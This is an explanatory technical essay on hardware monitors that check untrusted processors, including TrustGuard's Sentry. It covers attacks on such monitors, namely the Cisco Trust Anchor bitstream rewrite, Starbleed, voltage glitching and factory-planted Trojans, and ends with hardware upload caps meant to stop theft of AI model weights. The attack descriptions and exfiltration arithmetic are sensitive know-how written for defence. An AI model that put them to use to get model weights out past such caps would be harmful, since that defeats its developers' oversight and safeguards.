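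Much of a fast processor's complexity comes from executing instructions out of order. The processor predicts which way a program will branch, starts instructions early and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. DIVA keeps this machinery unchanged and adds a checker just before results become final. The processor passes each completed instruction to the checker in program order, together with its inputs and result. One part of the checker recomputes the result from those inputs, and another reads the inputs again from the registers and memory to confirm that the processor used the right ones. If anything differs, the checker substitutes the correct value and restarts the processor at the next instruction. A watchdog timer restarts the processor if it stops completing instructions.

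DIVA assumes that error-correcting codes protect stored data and that the checker receives an accurate record of the program's instructions. Those assumptions are reasonable against radiation, but a malicious processor could send a false record. Anyone who changes data in memory can also calculate a matching error-correcting code, because the calculation uses no secret. Ghosh (2017) points out in *TrustGuard*, a Princeton dissertation, that the checker and the processor also share a chip, so a saboteur at the factory could alter both.

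### From the processor's trace to the output buffer

TrustGuard puts the checker on its own chip, the Sentry, which a trusted factory could make separately, perhaps with older technology. The processor sends the Sentry a trace, or running record, of the instructions it has completed. For most instructions the trace contains only the result, because sending the inputs too would require too fast a link. Whenever the processor loads a new 64-byte line of memory into its first-level caches, it also sends the line to the Sentry, whose caches are the same size and hold the same contents.

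The Sentry reads the next instruction from its own cache, and the inputs from that cache or its own copy of the registers. It recomputes the result with its own arithmetic units and compares it with the one the processor reported. For a branch, it computes which instruction should come next, so it detects when the processor takes the wrong branch.

Most of the program's data doesn't fit in the Sentry's caches and stays in the computer's main memory, which an attacker may control. When a line that the program has changed leaves the Sentry's cache, the Sentry therefore calculates a code for it, using the same HMAC function as VRASED and a secret key:

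- Code = HMAC(Key, Data, Address, Counter)

The processor stores the code in main memory and has to send it back when the line returns. An attacker who changes the data can't calculate the new code without the key. Moving a line and its code to another location fails because the code depends on the address. The counter increases each time a changed line leaves the cache, so an old copy of the line no longer matches.

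An attacker might try to restore the old counter along with the old line, so the Sentry protects the counters with a Merkle tree. It calculates codes for groups of counters, then codes for groups of those codes, up to a single 128-bit root that never leaves the chip. An old counter would lead to a different root. The tree is small because it covers counters instead of data. Each data line has a 14-bit counter, and every 32 lines share a 64-bit counter, so the counters for 32 lines take up 512 bits, or one line. The Sentry can stop climbing the tree at the first code that it has already verified and still holds in its cache.

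These checks take time, so the Sentry starts using a new line before it has finished verifying it. Any output waits in a buffer until the Sentry has checked every instruction and every line of memory on which it depends. In simulations, the Sentry verified each instruction an average of 56 nanoseconds after the processor completed it. Communication between the chips took at least 50 of those nanoseconds.

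A small loader verifies each program's signature before starting it. The loader runs on the untrusted processor, but the Sentry checks its execution too. The manufacturer permanently stores the root of the loader's Merkle tree in the Sentry, so an altered loader fails the memory check.

### A falsified multiplication

Ghosh works through an attack in which a program multiplies the 1,000 in register r0 by 3 and puts the result in register r1. A sabotaged multiplier returns 4,000 instead of 3,000.

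1. The processor sends the line of memory that contains the instruction, with its code. The Sentry recalculates the code and confirms that nobody has changed the instruction.
2. The processor reports 4,000 as the result.
3. The Sentry provisionally puts 4,000 in its own copy of r1, so that it can begin checking later instructions.
4. It reads 1,000 from its own copy of r0, multiplies by 3 and gets 3,000.
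5. The two results differ, so the Sentry raises an alarm and blocks any output that depends on this instruction, directly or through later ones.

A saboteur could falsify the input instead. If the processor changes r0 to 1,001, it reports 3,003, which is correct for the altered input but doesn't match the Sentry's result, because the Sentry's copy of r0 still holds 1,000. The processor could also add 1 to r0 with an extra instruction that it leaves out of the trace. The next result calculated from r0 would then differ from the Sentry's.

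The Sentry takes longer to detect false values in memory. Suppose the processor should store 12 but stores 13. The Sentry's cache holds 12, and the Sentry calculates the line's code from that value when the line leaves the cache. When the processor later loads the line containing 13, the code doesn't match. Until then, any output must still agree with the Sentry's value of 12.

Like the iSight camera's light, the Sentry depends on information from the machine it monitors. It can use this information safely because it either recomputes what the processor reports or checks it with a key that the processor doesn't have.

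### Why checking can be slower than computing

Checking a single multiplication is no easier than computing it, because the Sentry has to multiply too. But the Sentry can check an instruction without waiting for the one before it, because it has the reported results of both. Suppose the next instruction in the example adds 1 to r1. The processor has to finish multiplying before it can add. The Sentry has already received both results, 4,000 and 4,001, and can check them at the same time. The addition passes, since 4,000 + 1 = 4,001, but the multiplication fails.

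Each check shows that a result is right *if* the earlier ones were right. When the Sentry starts from a correct state and every check passes, it follows by induction that all the results are right. The Sentry must not count an instruction as verified before the ones that precede it, but it can do the arithmetic for several at once. Ghosh compares four ways of checking a sequence of ten instructions, assuming that each check has four stages of one clock cycle each:

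| Method | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Finish each instruction before starting the next | 40 |
| Start a new instruction every cycle | 13 |
| Check up to four at once, but wait for earlier results | 8 |
| Check up to four at once, using the reported results | 6 |

The last method is also simpler than the one that takes eight cycles, which would need circuits to find instructions that are ready to check. The Sentry doesn't predict branches, reorder instructions or control main memory, because the processor has already done that work. It can also run at a lower clock speed, because a fast processor that can complete eight instructions per cycle seldom does. The processor often has to wait for memory or for earlier results.

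The saving is much larger for some problems. A SAT solver may spend hours searching for values that make a formula true, but a program can confirm the answer by reading through the formula once. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the solver run unchecked on many processor cores while the Sentry checks only the short program that confirms the answer. They describe databases and file systems as other good candidates. This approach is future work, but it might overcome an important limit of TrustGuard, which protects only a single-core processor. Giving each core its own Sentry would require more bandwidth between the chips than is feasible.

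### Simulated speed and attacks

Nobody had built a processor that could send the trace, so Zhang and colleagues simulated one with gem5, a program that models a computer cycle by cycle. The simulated 32-bit ARM processor ran at 2 gigahertz and could complete up to eight instructions per cycle. It ran 15 benchmarks: eight mostly integer programs and three floating-point programs from the standard SPEC collection, and four encryption and decryption tasks from OpenSSL. The researchers compared the processor's speed with and without TrustGuard.

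| Instructions checked at once | Sentry's clock | Link between the chips | Average loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 GHz | 32 GB/s | 14.2% |
| 8 | 1 GHz | 16 GB/s | 15.2% |
| 8 | 1 GHz | 8 GB/s | 27.9% |
| 8 | 500 MHz | 16 GB/s | 18.3% |
| 4 | 1 GHz | 16 GB/s | 16.8% |
| 2 | 1 GHz | 16 GB/s | 41.6% |

The paper's headline figure of less than 15% therefore applies only with the fastest link. With that link, the processor never waited for bandwidth, so most of the remaining loss probably came from fetching counters and codes, which increased memory accesses by 31.3%. A 4-gigahertz processor lost 27.9% even when the Sentry ran at 2 gigahertz. In Ghosh's earlier simulations, the loss was only 8.5% with a link of 10 gigabytes a second and four checks at once, but those simulations used different benchmarks and a smaller second-level cache.

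TrustGuard also increased energy use by 41%. The Sentry accounted for about half of the increase, and the link and the processor's extra work accounted for the rest. A second complete processor would have more than doubled energy use. The simulated Sentry based its codes on MD5, an old hash function. A new product would probably use a different one, which could change these figures.

To test security, Ghosh altered parts of the simulated computer to create 12 kinds of misbehaviour, including wrong arithmetic, skipped and reordered instructions, an extra pass through a loop, old data put back in memory, and an unsigned program trying to send output. TrustGuard detected or blocked all 12. The test shows that the mechanisms work, in a model of the Sentry, against the attacks they were meant to stop. Because the same team designed the defence and chose the attacks, it is weaker evidence about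 attacks the designers hadn't considered, like those that Bognar and colleagues found against VRASED.

### How simple the Sentry is

The team also built a prototype Sentry on an FPGA. Its hardware description is 3,543 lines long, compared with 7,270 for Leon3, a simple processor that executes instructions in order, and between about 15,000 and 23,000 for three out-of-order processors. The circuit that compares results takes only 60 lines. The floating-point unit takes 1,636, and the unit that checks memory takes 1,030.

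Lines of code are a rough measure of complexity, and Leon3 is written in VHDL, which tends to be wordier than the Verilog used for the Sentry. The prototype checks instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design, because the team had no complete open-source ARM processor to work with. The speed and simplicity figures therefore describe different versions of the Sentry.

Zhang and colleagues write that the Sentry is "incapable of initiating instruction execution on its own". It can only accept or reject a step the processor has already taken, and nothing in the trace can change the circuit that makes the comparison. In that sense it is a fixed-function monitor, but it is much closer to a processor than to the AND gate on a door lock. It has registers, integer and floating-point arithmetic, cryptographic circuits and a stored address for the next instruction. Adding a way to fetch and start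 instructions would produce most of a simple processor.

The Sentry also has far too many states to test them all. Two 64-kilobyte caches, the size used in the simulation, hold 2^20 bits, so they alone have 2^1,048,576 possible states. VRASED, by comparison, added 37 stored bits to its microcontroller. The Sentry would therefore need a mathematical proof to meet Anderson's requirement of complete analysis. The designers argue that such a proof is realistic because other researchers have formally verified simple in-order processors, but the 2019 paper doesn't include one for the Sentry's circuit.

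### What the Sentry doesn't stop

TrustGuard verifies that the computer has executed signed software correctly, but not that the software is safe. If a signed program has a flaw like the unchecked name length in the door lock's software, an attacker can take control of it, for example by building a weird machine from the program's own instructions. The processor would still execute every instruction correctly, so the Sentry would pass the output. The Sentry therefore removes the processor and main memory from the trusted computing base, but leaves in it the authority that signs the software and the software itself, which in Ghosh's design includes the operating system.

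TrustGuard doesn't guarantee that the computer keeps working, either. A hidden circuit can cut off the computer's output by producing wrong results, because the Sentry then blocks it. This may be acceptable for a computer that stores encryption keys, where no output is better than a leak, but not for one that must keep a pump running. DIVA could correct an error and continue, but a malicious processor could fail to cooperate.

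The Sentry also does not address covert channels. A malicious processor could send only correct messages but delay some of them slightly, so that an observer could read a delay as 1 and no delay as 0. At one bit per message, a 256-bit key would leak in 256 messages. The Sentry checks what the messages contain but does not detect information encoded in their timing. Secrets could also leak through the computer's power consumption or the pattern of its failures.

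The designers also assume that attackers have no physical access to the Sentry or the gap it bridges. Ghosh adds that the circuit board must be assembled in a trusted place, so that it contains no other route out. However well the Sentry worked, a hidden radio transmitter on the board would violate Anderson's second requirement, that the system always invoke the monitor.

### Prototypes and a machine-checked proof

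TrustGuard needs a specially modified processor, which is a practical obstacle. The processor has to send the trace, handle the counters and codes, and pause when the Sentry falls behind. Stephen Beard, one of the Princeton researchers, has since supervised students at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) who are developing the design further. A second version moved the Sentry's control into software, using compiler tools, but slowed the checked programs significantly (Alt, 2024, *Hardware Control Unit for Trusted Program Verification System*).

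Alt designed a hardware controller to recover the speed with far fewer changes to the processor. The controller isn't part of the trusted computing base. In tests it handled one instruction per clock cycle once running steadily, with an average delay of 45 cycles when the data it needed wasn't in the cache. The tests ran standard benchmark programs, so they can't rule out errors in cases the benchmarks don't reach, although Alt describes them as verifying the controller's correctness.

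Large data transfers are another problem. According to the Cal Poly thesis *Bonsai Merkle Tree Streams*, TrustGuard could send or receive only eight bytes at a time, and large transfers displaced more useful data from the computer's caches. The thesis proposes a small dedicated cache and a faster way to traverse the Merkle tree, so that the Sentry can verify large blocks of memory as a stream. It offers a design and a proof of concept for later students to build on.

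Earlier researchers had proved on paper that the relationship between the processor and the Sentry is correct, but readers can overlook gaps in a written proof. In *Machine-Checked Proofs for Correctness Guarantees in Containment Architectures*, Russ (2025) rewrote the proof in Agda, a language in which a computer checks every step, and built a framework for verifying programs that run within the system. Russ calls this the first step towards a formally verified TrustGuard. The proof covers how the processor and the Sentry work together, so engineers would still have to prove that the Sentry's Verilog matches the model and check that the manufactured chip matches the Verilog.

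## The Cisco Trust Anchor flaw and other ways a fixed circuit can change

A complete proof of the Sentry's design would give little assurance if the chip on the board differed from that design, or if an attacker could later change the chip. In May 2019 Red Balloon Security, a company that studies embedded devices, disclosed that attackers could change a security circuit in many of Cisco's routers, switches and firewalls. The circuit, which Cisco called the Trust Anchor module, was an FPGA, and the computer it guarded could rewrite the FPGA's bitstream.

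An intruder who takes over a router usually tries to alter its startup software to keep control after a restart. Cisco meant to prevent this with a chain of trust, in which hardware checks the first piece of software and every later level must also pass a check. *Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor* (Kataria, Housley et al., 2019) describes how the chain begins on one router, the ASR 1001-X. At power-on, the FPGA loads its bitstream from a flash memory chip, supplies the main processor with its first instructions, and checks the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. If the bootloader has changed, the FPGA resets the processor, but only after about 100 seconds. The altered software runs in the meantime, which Kataria and colleagues consider a design flaw.

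### A monitor that the router could rewrite

Cisco needed a way to update the module, so the router's operating system included a utility that wrote new bitstreams to the flash chip. Neither the utility nor the FPGA checked where a bitstream came from. Anyone who controlled the operating system could therefore change the module, even though its purpose was to catch intruders who had gained that control.

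The bitstream's secret format gave some protection, because reconstructing a whole circuit from its bitstream is extremely difficult. But Kataria and colleagues needed to understand only the pins, and FPGAs of this family have only a few hundred pins, compared with tens of thousands of logic cells. Changing 15 bytes disabled the output that reset the processor, so the circuit could still detect an altered bootloader but could no longer act on it. The bitstream also carried a checksum to catch accidental errors, but anyone can recalculate a checksum of that kind after a deliberate change.

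The router's processor could run when the FPGA sent no signal, whereas CERN's interlock stops the beam when the signal is absent. A router designed like the interlock would have stayed off when its monitor lost its output. That design would not have stopped an attacker who replaced the entire bitstream with a circuit that always gave permission.

The change survived restarts. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Cisco Trust Anchor module (TAm) improperly checks code* (2019), an attacker could also block the later updates that Cisco needed to repair the module. The attack required administrator privileges on the router, but a separate flaw in the web interface let a logged-in user run commands remotely with full privileges.

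Cisco listed more than 100 affected product families. In its advisory, it said that an attacker would need a different exploit for each hardware platform and that it knew of no malicious use. It offered no workaround, and scheduled fixes for some products as late as January 2020. Most of the fixes required customers to reprogram, on site, a component that the device needs for normal operation, and a failed attempt could make the device unusable. A Cisco spokesperson disputed the flaw's name, saying that the flaw concerned the company's Secure Boot feature and did not directly involve the Trust Anchor module. The researchers replied that Cisco's patent shows the module carrying out secure boot.

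Cisco's updates corrected the faulty access check but left the bitstream rewritable. Kataria and colleagues therefore thought new flaws might emerge, and argued that a proper repair needed new hardware. They called a reprogrammable FPGA a "mismatch" for a monitor that must be immutable. Macadam's hardsec design also uses reprogrammable FPGAs but gives them a separate management path, so the problem seems to be Cisco's wiring as much as its choice of chip. If the flash chip had been reachable only through a connector inside the case, control of the operating system would not have been enough to rewrite the bitstream, but someone would have had to open every router for each update.

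An attacker's change would also have been hard to notice, because nothing checked the bitstream while the router was in service. Kataria and colleagues recommend continuous checks of every part in the chain of trust. The FPGA can't reliably check itself once an attacker has rewritten its configuration, so a separate component has to read it and compare it with the original. That component needs protection too, which is the regress that Lee described.

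### Starbleed and encrypted bitstreams

Many FPGAs offer a stronger defence, which the chip in Cisco's router did not use. The owner stores a secret key in the FPGA and encrypts the bitstream with it. The FPGA decrypts the bitstream as it loads and should reject any bitstream that someone without the key has made or altered. The encryption hides the design from competitors, and an HMAC inside the bitstream reveals changes.

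*The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2020) showed that a flaw it named Starbleed broke this protection completely on the 7-Series, a popular family of FPGAs from Xilinx, and partly on the older Virtex-6. The FPGA acted on parts of a file before it had finished the HMAC check on the whole, and some decrypted data survived the reset that followed a failed check. An attacker could therefore use the FPGA itself to decrypt the owner's bitstream, which took 3 hours and 42 minutes for one mid-sized chip. The HMAC key was inside the encrypted file, so an attacker who had decrypted the file could also forge the HMAC and load a different circuit.

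Earlier attacks on the same chips needed physical access and often costly equipment, such as tools to measure power consumption or observe the transistors with infrared light. Starbleed needs only a connection to the FPGA's configuration interface. In some products a microcontroller provides that connection, and if the microcontroller is on a network, the attack may work remotely.

Xilinx confirmed the flaw a day after the researchers reported it and agreed that only a change to the silicon could fix it. Christof Paar, one of the researchers, said the same (Ruhr University Bochum, 2020). The 7-Series accounted for about 35% of Xilinx's revenue at the time, and FPGAs can stay in use for decades. Xilinx's newer UltraScale chips were not affected. Owners of the older chips could only replace them or keep attackers away from the configuration interface.

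An FPGA that accepted only signed or encrypted bitstreams would have been a great improvement for Cisco. But the circuit that checks the bitstreams is fixed, and Starbleed was an error in that circuit. Designers could not patch it, although they could still patch everything else on the chip.

### Faults from voltage and clock

A circuit can also stop following its truth table without anyone changing its configuration. Signals take time to pass through gates, and they must settle before the next clock tick updates the stored bits. A drop in supply voltage makes transistors switch more slowly, and an early clock tick gives the signals less time to settle. Either can make a stored bit take the wrong value. In the message counter, one badly timed disturbance could clear the count or let the 1,001st message through.

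Software can sometimes cause such faults. In December 2019, researchers published an attack called Plundervolt on SGX, an Intel feature meant to protect a program's data even from the operating system. SGX kept the operating system out of the protected memory, but privileged software could still lower the processor's voltage. At the right level, calculations inside SGX went wrong in ways that revealed cryptographic keys. Intel released an update that locks the voltage setting, so owners who had been lowering the voltage to reduce heat or save the battery lost that option.

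A fixed-function monitor has the same weakness if the computer it watches controls the monitor's power or clock. Giving the monitor its own voltage regulator and oscillator fixes this but adds parts to the board.

An attacker with physical access to the device has more options, as a public contest showed. Raspberry Pi offered $20,000 to anyone who could extract a secret from its RP2350 microcontroller, and announced in January 2025 that several people had succeeded. The chip keeps its security settings in write-once memory. Aedan Cullen, one of the winners, disturbed that memory's power supply while the chip was starting. The chip misread the settings and turned on debugging access that they should have permanently disabled. The stored bits never changed, but the design depended on the chip always reading them correctly. The RP2350's detectors for sudden voltage changes did not stop the attack.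 Later that year Raspberry Pi released a revised chip that fixed several of the flaws.

Sensors are still the usual defence. Bank card chips commonly reset when the voltage, clock frequency or temperature leaves its normal range. Each sensor adds circuitry and may trigger when nothing is wrong, so a designer again has to balance the risk of missing faults against the risk of stopping needlessly. The sensors also have to cover every power supply that matters.

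Redundancy is the other common defence. A second copy of the monitor can repeat each decision, but two copies on the same power supply may fail in the same way at the same moment, which is the common-cause failure that worries the NRC. Running the second copy a few clock ticks behind the first helps, because a brief disturbance then catches the two at different points in the calculation. The second copy roughly doubles the logic. Representing "permit" as a pattern of, say, eight bits instead of a single 1 takes less logic. If every other pattern means "block", a fault that flips one or two bits of a "permit" stops the action, and a fault would have to set all eight bits correctly to allow a forbidden action.

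### Changes made at the factory

Someone at a factory can alter a chip before the owner sees it. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) extended work from the previous year on a change that is very hard to see. Manufacturers add traces of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to determine how each region conducts. A dishonest factory can swap the dopants in a few transistors so that a gate outputs 1 whatever its inputs, without adding any transistors or wires.

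The main example was a random number generator based on one that Intel used in its Ivy Bridge processors. Other circuits use its 128-bit outputs as secret keys, so nobody should be able to predict them. The generator encrypts its internal bits to produce its output, and the Trojan holds most of those bits constant. The output still looks random because encrypted data looks random even when little of the input varies. According to Becker (2013), it passes a standard set of randomness tests when only 32 bits vary. An attacker who knows about the change can then try every possibility within minutes. The generator's built-in self-test also failed to detect the change, because it compares a short checksum instead of the full output, and two different outputs can have the same checksum.

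A random number generator is an unusually good target for sabotage because a tester can't predict its next output. Sabotage is much easier to detect in a small monitor. If a dopant change fixed the output of one gate in the speed limiter, the limiter would either behave as before or give a wrong answer for at least one of the 256 settings, and a tester who tried all 256 on the finished chip would find the error. The exhaustive tests that the NRC asks for therefore partly protect against sabotage as well as mistakes, but they don't measure how quickly a chip will age. Becker and colleagues mention an earlier Trojan that changed the concentration of dopants so that a chip would age and fail sooner.

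Such a test also assumes that the chip's behaviour depends only on its inputs and the stored bits in its design. In 2016 a University of Michigan team that included DIVA's designer, Todd Austin, created a Trojan called A2 that violates this assumption. A2 is a tiny analogue circuit among the digital gates. It gains a little electric charge whenever a certain wire switches, and the charge leaks away unless the wire keeps switching often. When the charge is high enough, the circuit flips one stored bit, which in the team's processor gave an ordinary program full privileges. The charge is a form of memory that appears in no truth table, so a tester who tries every input from every known state may never trigger the Trojan. The team built A2 into a real chip, and ordinary test programs did not trigger it.

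*A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) notes that the A2 Trojan also got past split manufacturing, in which no single factory makes every layer of the chip. It describes an arms race between Trojans and detection methods that seems to favour the attacker.

The most thorough way to look for added circuitry is to open a chip, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design. This finds extra wires and transistors very reliably, but it is slow and expensive. It also destroys the chip, so an owner can inspect only a sample and must assume the remaining chips match it. Becker and colleagues thought that checking dopants across millions of transistors was impractical. In 2014 Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed that an electron microscope could distinguish the dopants, which made the Trojan easier to detect but did not make inspection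 cheaper.

Testers can also compare a chip's power consumption with that of a chip known to be clean. According to Becker and colleagues, this typically misses Trojans less than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the size of the whole design. In a processor with 10 million gates, a Trojan of several hundred gates could go unnoticed. In a separate monitor of 500 gates, even one extra gate would be well above that limit. This is a good reason to put the monitor on a different chip from the processor. The method is less promising against dopant changes, because they add no gates.

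Nobody knows how often factories do this. Becker and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a hardware Trojan in practice. Mavroudis and colleagues list errors in commercial and military chips that looked suspicious, but investigators eventually attributed all of them to honest mistakes. Fraud in the supply chain is better documented. In 2010 US prosecutors charged the chip broker VisionTech with selling counterfeits, many of them destined for equipment such as train brakes and missile control systems. A counterfeit monitor could fail simply because it is poorly made.

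### Several suppliers

*A Touch of Evil* assumes that some chips are bad and nobody can tell which. Its system, Myst, protects cryptographic keys by dividing each one among several chips from different suppliers. Suppose the key is a single digit, 7, and three chips hold the shares 4, 8 and 5. The shares add up to 17, whose last digit is the key. Someone who knows only two of the shares learns nothing about the key, because the third is equally likely to be any digit. In Myst, each chip generates its own share at random and never reveals it. To decrypt a message, each chip does part of the calculation with its share, and only the combined result is useful.

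The key stays secret as long as one chip in the group is honest. If each supplier has an independent probability *p* of being compromised, the probability that a group of *k* chips is secure is:

- P(secure) = 1 − *p*^*k*

If each supplier has a one-in-ten chance of being compromised, a single chip is secure with probability 90%, and a set of three chips from independent suppliers with probability 99.9%. The cost grows in proportion to the number of chips, while the chance of failure shrinks exponentially. This calculation relies heavily on the suppliers being independent. Two brands of chip made in the same factory count as one supplier, and a buyer may not know which brands share a factory.

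The prototype had 120 smart-card chips on one board, in 40 groups of three. Together they performed up to 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second. A decryption took about 119 milliseconds, and adding chips to the group increased that by less than 1%, because the chips work at the same time. Creating a new key was slower, since the chips have to exchange messages first. A group of three took about 0.3 seconds longer than a single chip, and a group of ten took nearly twice as long as a single chip.

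In Myst, an FPGA passed messages between the smart cards. The FPGA was from the 7-Series, which the Starbleed attack later broke, but Myst's designers had already treated it as untrusted. It could delay or discard messages, but it could not forge them or learn a key.

Every chip in a group has to take part, so one bad chip can stop the group from working. Other arrangements give up some secrecy to avoid this:

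| Arrangement | Bad chips before the key is at risk | Chips that can stop without stopping the group |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1 | 0 |
| Three chips, all needed | 3 | 0 |
| Three chips, any two needed | 2 | 1 |

Myst's chips all run software that follows the same protocol, so an error in that software could defeat the whole group, however different the chips are. The operator also has to install the software correctly and choose suppliers well.

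An owner can apply the same principle to a monitor that only outputs "permit" or "block" and has no key to divide. Three chips from different suppliers can each control a switch, with the three switches in series on one supply wire. Current flows only if all three chips permit it, so one sound chip can block a forbidden action. However, any one chip can also block a lawful action. If that is unacceptable, the chips can decide by majority vote, but then two bad chips can outvote the sound one. Using different chips doesn't correct a mistake in the rule they all enforce. The owner also has to pay for three designs, three sets of tests and the monitoring of three supply chains.

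### Permanence against patching

For each part of a monitor, a designer has to choose between the risk that it is too easy to change, as Cisco's module was, and the risk that a flaw in it cannot be fixed, as happened with Xilinx's FPGAs. The designer makes this choice by deciding how the chip stores its configuration.

| Configuration | What an attacker needs to change it | How the owner repairs an error |
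|---|---|---|
| Fixed in gates or write-once memory | Physical replacement of the chip, or sabotage during manufacture | Replace every chip |
| Rewritable, but only through a physical switch or connector | Access to the device | Visit every device |
| Rewritable with a signed file | The signing key, or an error in the signature check | Send out a file |
| Rewritable by the computer it guards | Control of that computer | Send out a file |

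Cisco's customers had the protection described in the last row of the table, but also much of the inconvenience described in the second, because the reprogramming had to be done on site. Signed files seem to be the best compromise, and may be the only affordable one for a monitor installed in a million meters, but they add the signature check and the keeper of the key to the trusted computing base. Whoever holds the key can change every monitor at once, which would be a serious obstacle to using them between rival states. The monitor also needs a way to reject old files, or an attacker could reload an earlier version with a valid signature and a known flaw.

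AMD's processors accept updates to their microcode, the low-level instructions that control how the processor carries out a program, only if AMD has signed the updates. In March 2025 Google researchers explained that the signature check relied on an unsuitable function and on a key that AMD had taken from a published example. Anyone with full control of the operating system could therefore make the processor accept forged microcode. AMD fixed the check with an update. The ability to update the microcode had exposed the processors to attack, but without it AMD would have had to replace them. Owners of Xilinx's 7-Series chips did have to replace theirs to get a complete repair.

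TU Graz's lecture slides on Starbleed (2023) advise designers to "minimize the unpatchable part", use reconfigurable logic for the rest, and authenticate data well before using it. Minimizing the unpatchable part agrees with Anderson's third requirement, since a part that nobody can repair most needs complete analysis beforehand, and only a small part can be analyzed completely. Cryptographic checks are harder to get right than a comparison with a limit, as both Xilinx and AMD found.

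For some rules, the designer can use both a permanent circuit and a patchable one, because two monitors in series enforce the rules of both. Suppose a motor should run no faster than 100 today, but the owner may want to change that limit later. A permanent circuit could block every setting above 150, and a patchable one behind it could block every setting above 100. An attacker who rewrites the patchable circuit can then raise the speed to 150 but no further. Apple's camera light reportedly works similarly, since software can dim it but fixed connections keep it visible.

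The permanent limit has to be loose enough that the owner will never need to exceed it, because nobody can correct it if it is too strict. If it is too loose, the patchable circuit still gives some protection. This arrangement works well for speeds, temperatures and counts, which have a natural outer limit. It is much less useful for checking documents, because their formats keep changing and no single number separates safe files from dangerous ones.

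## Hardware limits on what can leave an AI data centre

A fixed circuit can easily limit the number of bits that leave a building, because bits are simple to count. AI companies are interested in such limits because the thing they most want to protect, a model's weights, is very large. The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training, and a thief who copied them could run the model elsewhere, without the developer's safeguards. A model's weights often take up a terabyte (8 trillion bits) or more, while the answer to a typical question takes up only a few kilobytes.

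Unlike a guard between two military networks, a limit on upload volume doesn't have to tell good data from bad. A thief who encrypts the weights, or hides them in a million chat replies, still has to get all those bits out. Ryan Greenblatt proposed such a limit in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Greenblatt saw about a 60% chance that compressing a model's output and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence, even without strong guarantees.

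| Speed of the outgoing link | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

Over 93 days, the owner has many chances to notice the theft, and newer models may make the stolen one less valuable. But *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that a thief can first compress the weights by a factor of 16 or more. The owner therefore has to set the cap based on the compressed size.

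### A counter on the outgoing wire

The most obvious circuit adds up the bytes sent since midnight and blocks everything once the total reaches a daily allowance. At an average of 1 megabit per second, the allowance is 10.8 billion bytes, which requires a 34-bit counter. However, an attacker can send one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after it.

A token bucket avoids this. Its counter holds the number of bytes that the computer may send at that moment. A clock adds 1 every 8 microseconds, or 125,000 times a second, until the counter reaches its maximum. The circuit then treats each packet as follows:

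- Permit = Packet length ≤ Allowance
- next Allowance = Allowance − Packet length, if the packet passes

A 20-bit counter has a maximum of 1,048,575, so a service that has been quiet can send about a megabyte at once. In any period of *T* seconds, the total can't exceed 1,048,575 + 125,000*T* bytes. Producing one tick every 8 microseconds from a 125-megahertz clock takes another ten bits. The decision therefore depends on 30 stored bits, fewer than VRASED added to its microcontroller. The circuit also needs a buffer to hold each packet while it measures the length, because it can't rely on the length stated in the packet's header.

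A slow wire can do the same job without a counter. Suppose a circuit reads the outgoing line a million times a second, using its own clock, and passes on a 0 or a 1 each time. No more than a million bits a second can get through, whatever the sender does. However, capacity left unused in quiet periods can't be carried over to busy ones.

In either design, the computers behind the cap must not be able to raise the limit, speed up the clock or reset the counter. The token bucket should also start empty, because if it starts full, an attacker who can restart it once a second can get more than 8 megabits a second through a 1-megabit cap. The owner will eventually want to raise the cap as traffic grows. A switch in a locked cabinet would allow this without letting software change the cap, while a setting that administrators can change over the network could fail as Cisco's module did.

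The cap also has to apply to the total data leaving the building. If each of 10,000 servers has its own cap, an attacker who controls them all can take a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each.

### How much a busy service has to send

The owner can't set the cap below the amount of data that customers need. Public usage figures count tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and usually combine input with output. The most recent figure, from *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), is roughly 25 trillion tokens a day for OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. If a tenth of these tokens are output, at two bytes each, the providers together send about 5 terabytes a day through OpenRouter.

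A large provider may send out as much data in a day as its model's weights contain. The post *text compression can help secure model weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day, and that a leading model is about the same size. One commenter, extrapolating from Google's published totals for 2025, suggested 1 to 10 terabytes of output a day for each data centre and the same range for the weights. These are rough guesses. A service that sends 1 terabyte a day needs a cap on outgoing data of at least 93 megabits per second, and at that speed a 1-terabyte model can leave in a day.

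*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that 72 chips serving a large open model need to send about 1.4 megabytes of text a second. Just eight such groups would produce about a terabyte a day. Images need more bandwidth. In the paper's tests, a service generating one image every two seconds sent bursts of about 700 kilobytes a second.

A thief who used the entire cap would cut off every customer, and the provider would surely notice. The thief could instead take a tenth of the capacity for ten days. The cap gives the provider time to detect a theft, and it matters most against thefts that would otherwise be too fast for anyone to respond to. If monitoring has a 10% chance of catching a theft on any given day, a one-day theft succeeds 90% of the time, a ten-day theft 35% of the time, and a 33-day theft 3% of the time.

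Compressing the text before it reaches the cap lets the owner set a lower limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the post, studies how far text can be compressed. In the method that preserves the text exactly, a small language model predicts each token, and the compressor uses fewer bits for tokens to which the model gave a higher probability. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. A decompressor outside the data centre uses a copy of the small model to recover the text. The text shrinks further if the large model first rewrites its answer as briefly as possible, though the customer then gets a different text.

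| Treatment of 1 terabyte of text a day | Compressed size | Lowest possible cap | Time to steal 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93 Mbit/s | 1 day |
| gzip, a common compression program | 33% | 31 Mbit/s | 3 days |
| Prediction by a language model | 10% | 9.3 Mbit/s | 10 days |
| Short rewrite, then prediction | 3% | 2.8 Mbit/s | 33 days |

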